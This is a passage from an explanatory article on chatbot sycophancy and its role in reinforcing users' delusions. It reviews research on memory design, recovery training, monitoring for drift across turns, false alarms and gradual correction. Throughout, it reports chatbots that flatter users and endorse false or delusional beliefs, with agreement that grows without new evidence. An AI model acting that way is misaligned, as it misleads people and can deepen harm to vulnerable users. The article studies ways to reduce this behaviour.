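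Chatbots with memory can be made less sycophantic without removing the memory. Bensal and colleagues found that including the chatbot's side of the conversation in memory, or saving a summary instead of isolated notes, reduced sycophancy without making the system worse at remembering facts. OpenAI listed better use of memory as one of the changes that may have combined to make GPT-4o so sycophantic in April 2025.

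Developers can also train chatbots to recover without clearing anything. Mehta and colleagues argue that tests should measure whether a chatbot can return to a sound position after a harmful reply, since some harmful replies are inevitable among billions of messages. Anthropic tested this in Opus 4.7 by taking real conversations in which earlier versions of Claude had been sycophantic, showing them to the new model as if it had written the replies itself, and grading what it wrote next. This makes the halved rate more relevant to long conversations than a result from fresh chats would be. However, users had chosen to send these conversations to Anthropic as feedback, and another copy of Claude graded the replies.

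Clearing the history also removes the facts and preferences that make a long conversation useful. A convinced user can undo it by pasting old messages into a new chat, as one participant in the delusion logs did.

### Watching for drift

If beliefs grow through many small pushes, a safeguard that checks each reply separately may miss the problem. Mehta and colleagues recommend detecting escalation across turns and interrupting it. Their results suggest there would often be time to do this. In about a quarter of chatbot messages, the chatbot's own earlier endorsements had multiplied its odds of endorsing a delusion by at least seven. This influence tended to last, with high values at one reply still predicting higher values up to 17 replies later.

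OpenAI already tracks some risks in this way. Its *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes "safety summaries", short factual notes about earlier warning signs that the chatbot can see in later chats. Unlike the memory systems that Bensal and colleagues tested, these summaries record reasons for caution instead of the user's opinions. OpenAI also trained ChatGPT to connect warning signs within a chat. In tests with long single conversations, safe responses improved by 50% for suicide and self-harm and by 16% for harm to others. With several chats and the summaries, GPT-5.5 Instant improved by 39% and 52% respectively. Users showed no meaningful preference between ordinary replies with and without the summaries. OpenAI doesn't give the rates before the changes, so these percentages don't show how many replies were still unsafe.

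OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports further gains, again in conversations about self-harm and violence, where typically no single message reveals the danger. A belief that grows slowly is harder to recognise because there may be no dangerous request to connect with the earlier messages. A monitor for sycophancy would have to detect that the chatbot's agreement was growing without new evidence to justify it.

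False alarms would be a serious problem. Suppose a monitor flags 90% of users with signs of psychosis or mania and 1% of everyone else. If 0.07% of users have such signs, as OpenAI has estimated, the monitor would raise about 16 false alarms for every correct flag. Mehta and colleagues say their own labelling method may misread religious beliefs, fiction and jokes, and isn't accurate enough for diagnosis, screening or automatic enforcement. A mild response, such as giving the chatbot a neutral summary and fresh sources, would do less harm to people flagged by mistake than restricting their accounts.

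Experts also disagree about what a chatbot should do once it detects a problem. The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations* reports that a 2025 update increased compliance with OpenAI's rules from 27% to 92% of replies to psychosis-related prompts. But the technology newsletter Platformer reports that the physicians and psychologists advising the company disagreed up to 29% of the time on whether a reply was desirable, and that users can easily ignore advice to take a break or call a crisis line.

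### Do users ignore blunt correction?

Making a chatbot more accurate helps only if the user still listens to it. In bounded confidence models, people ignore views too far from their own, so a correction that is too large has no effect. A chatbot could instead correct the user in small steps.

The earlier user at 0.6 ignored a fair chatbot's reply of 0 because it was more than 0.3 away. The author calculates that a chatbot that always replies 0.3 below the user's current opinion would bring them within 0.3 of the fair position after about 11 turns. If the chatbot then replied at 0, the user would settle at 0.1, closer to the fair position than the 0.2 they reached with a partly sycophantic chatbot.

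A chatbot that pretended to half-believe a false claim would still be sycophantic. It could correct the person gradually and honestly by choosing which true points to raise first. With someone who thinks they have made a great mathematical discovery, it might first ask how to test one formula and leave the claim about the fate of the world until later.

People usually take disagreement into account. In the number-sequence experiment, participants became less confident when the chatbot's examples contradicted their guesses. Delusions may be different. Mehta and colleagues cite work in psychotherapy suggesting that contradicting delusions often fails, and say that researchers still need to study how chatbots' corrections affect people who have them. Correction in steps is therefore most worth testing for firmly held beliefs, with a mental health professional involved if the user may be ill.
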